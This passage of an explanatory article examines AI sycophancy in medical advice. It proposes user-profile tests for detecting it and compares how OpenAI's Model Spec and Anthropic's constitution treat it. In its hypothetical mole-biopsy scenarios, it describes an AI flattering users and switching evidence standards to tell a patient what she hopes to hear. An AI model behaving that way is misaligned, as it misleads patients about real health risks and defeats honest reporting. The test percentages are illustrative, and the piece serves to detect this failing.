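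Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusions. According to Lee, telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. Having the models check their own answers first increased the reduction to 77%. Nobody has shown that the same instructions would protect real patients.

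### Adopting a standard because of its answer

These studies measure whether a model agrees with people or favours their side. An AI that adapts to how people reason can also be sycophantic in a less obvious way, by adopting a user's standard of evidence *because* that standard gives the answer she wants.

Suppose a patient's mole has two warning signs, which is enough for a biopsy. She hopes to avoid one and says she trusts experience more than checklists. Three of her relatives had similar moles, all harmless. The AI reasons from those cases, as she would, and tells her she can wait, which looks like respect for her reasoning style.

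Now suppose the relatives' moles were cancerous and hers has only one warning sign. An AI that applied her standard would urge her to have the biopsy, even if she didn't want it. A sycophantic AI would switch to the checklist. Either AI could give a coherent explanation with no false statements, so a single conversation wouldn't reveal the sycophancy.

Users are unlikely to notice sycophancy on their own. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study in which people grew suspicious of a chatbot that changed its opinion to match theirs and also complimented them heavily. Without the compliments, they noticed the changes much less, and many considered the chatbot more authentic.

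### A test with two user profiles

A developer can look for ordinary sycophancy by giving a model the same facts under two user profiles. For example, she could write descriptions of 200 different moles and submit each one twice, once from a user who hopes to avoid a biopsy and once from a user who wants one. Neither profile would contain any medical information. Suppose the model recommends a biopsy in 60% of cases for the first user and 90% for the second. The gap is 30 points, with a margin of error of about

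1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200 + 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.08

or 8 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Running the same cases without a profile would show which users get distorted advice. If the model recommends a biopsy 85% of the time without one, it is mostly deferring to people who want reassurance, which is the more dangerous mistake. The developer should also test a profile with irrelevant details, since Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated conversations can change a model's answers.

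Detecting the less obvious kind of sycophancy takes four profiles, which vary both the standard the user prefers and the answer she hopes for. In each case, the checklist should favour a biopsy and the relatives' experience should favour waiting. The developer then counts how often the model bases its advice on the checklist. The results might look like this:

| | Wants a biopsy | Wants to wait |
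|---|---|---|
| Trusts checklists | 90% | 60% |
| Trusts experience | 70% | 20% |

On average, the model uses the checklist 75% of the time for people who trust checklists and 45% for people who trust experience, a 30-point difference that reflects adaptation to the user's reasoning norm. But it also uses the checklist 80% of the time for people who want a biopsy and 40% for people who want to wait. This 40-point difference is sycophancy, because what someone hopes to hear doesn't affect which evidence is good. The developer should then repeat the test with the evidence reversed, so that the checklist favours waiting. A sycophantic model would now use the checklist more for people who want to wait.

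A model could pass this test and still give bad advice. If it always reasoned from relatives' moles for people who trust experience, it wouldn't be flattering them, but its advice would rest on three moles, which are weak evidence for any user.

### When two users should get different answers

Some differences between users are good reasons for different advice. Suppose the chance that a mole is cancerous is 3%. One patient thinks a biopsy is worth having if the chance is above 1%. Another dreads a scar on her face and, after thinking about it, would accept a biopsy only if the chance were above 5%. The AI can recommend a biopsy to the first patient and a later check to the second, as long as it tells both 3%. Telling the second patient 1% would lead to the same advice, but she wouldn't know how much risk she was accepting to avoid a scar. Developers should ask the model for its estimate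 as well as its recommendation, and check that the user's wishes and values don't change the estimate.

The estimate should change if the patients' risks differ. A patient whose sister had melanoma is more likely to have it herself, whether she hopes for a biopsy or dreads one. Circumstances can also change the advice without changing the estimate. Advice to look again in three months isn't much use to someone who is about to spend a year on a ship.

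A legitimate difference in how an AI answers different users should remain when what the user wants to hear changes. If a patient's dislike of scars raises her threshold for cutting into a mole she would rather leave alone, it should also raise her threshold for a mole on the same cheek that worries her, unless she says the worry changes how she feels about the scar.

### What developers' rules allow to vary

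OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company wants its models to behave. Under the April 2025 Model Spec, which was in place during the GPT-4o update, the factual content of an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. The model may acknowledge a user's opinion or sympathise with it, but it shouldn't change its position just to agree.

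Tone and style can vary much more, and so can the handling of some controversial subjects. Under the Model Spec, when a subject is contentious in one culture but not in another, the model should by default follow the cultural context, which it can infer from the language of the conversation. This might permit a model to write different insurance slogans in Chinese and English, but not to give different estimates of whether a mole is cancerous.

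After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users across every culture. That is a good reason to let people choose how blunt a chatbot is, but it doesn't justify letting them choose what it says the evidence shows.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly lets users ask for harsher feedback or coarser language, but rules out flattery and even white lies. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put things kindly, but it shouldn't mislead anyone, and it should express as much confidence as the evidence supports. The constitution also includes a version of the disclosure test, which treats influence Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

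OpenAI's rule about phrasing is easier to check, because the two-profile test measures almost exactly what the rule forbids. But the rule doesn't clearly cover a user who asks for a different standard of evidence, since her request goes beyond phrasing. Anthropic's constitution comes closer to addressing this. It allows Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes the framework clear, for instance by explaining what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. Claude could therefore tell a patient what her grandmother's tradition holds about moles on the left side of the body. If she then asked whether she needs a biopsy, Claude would have to answer from the medical evidence, because she would now be asking about her mole rather than the tradition.
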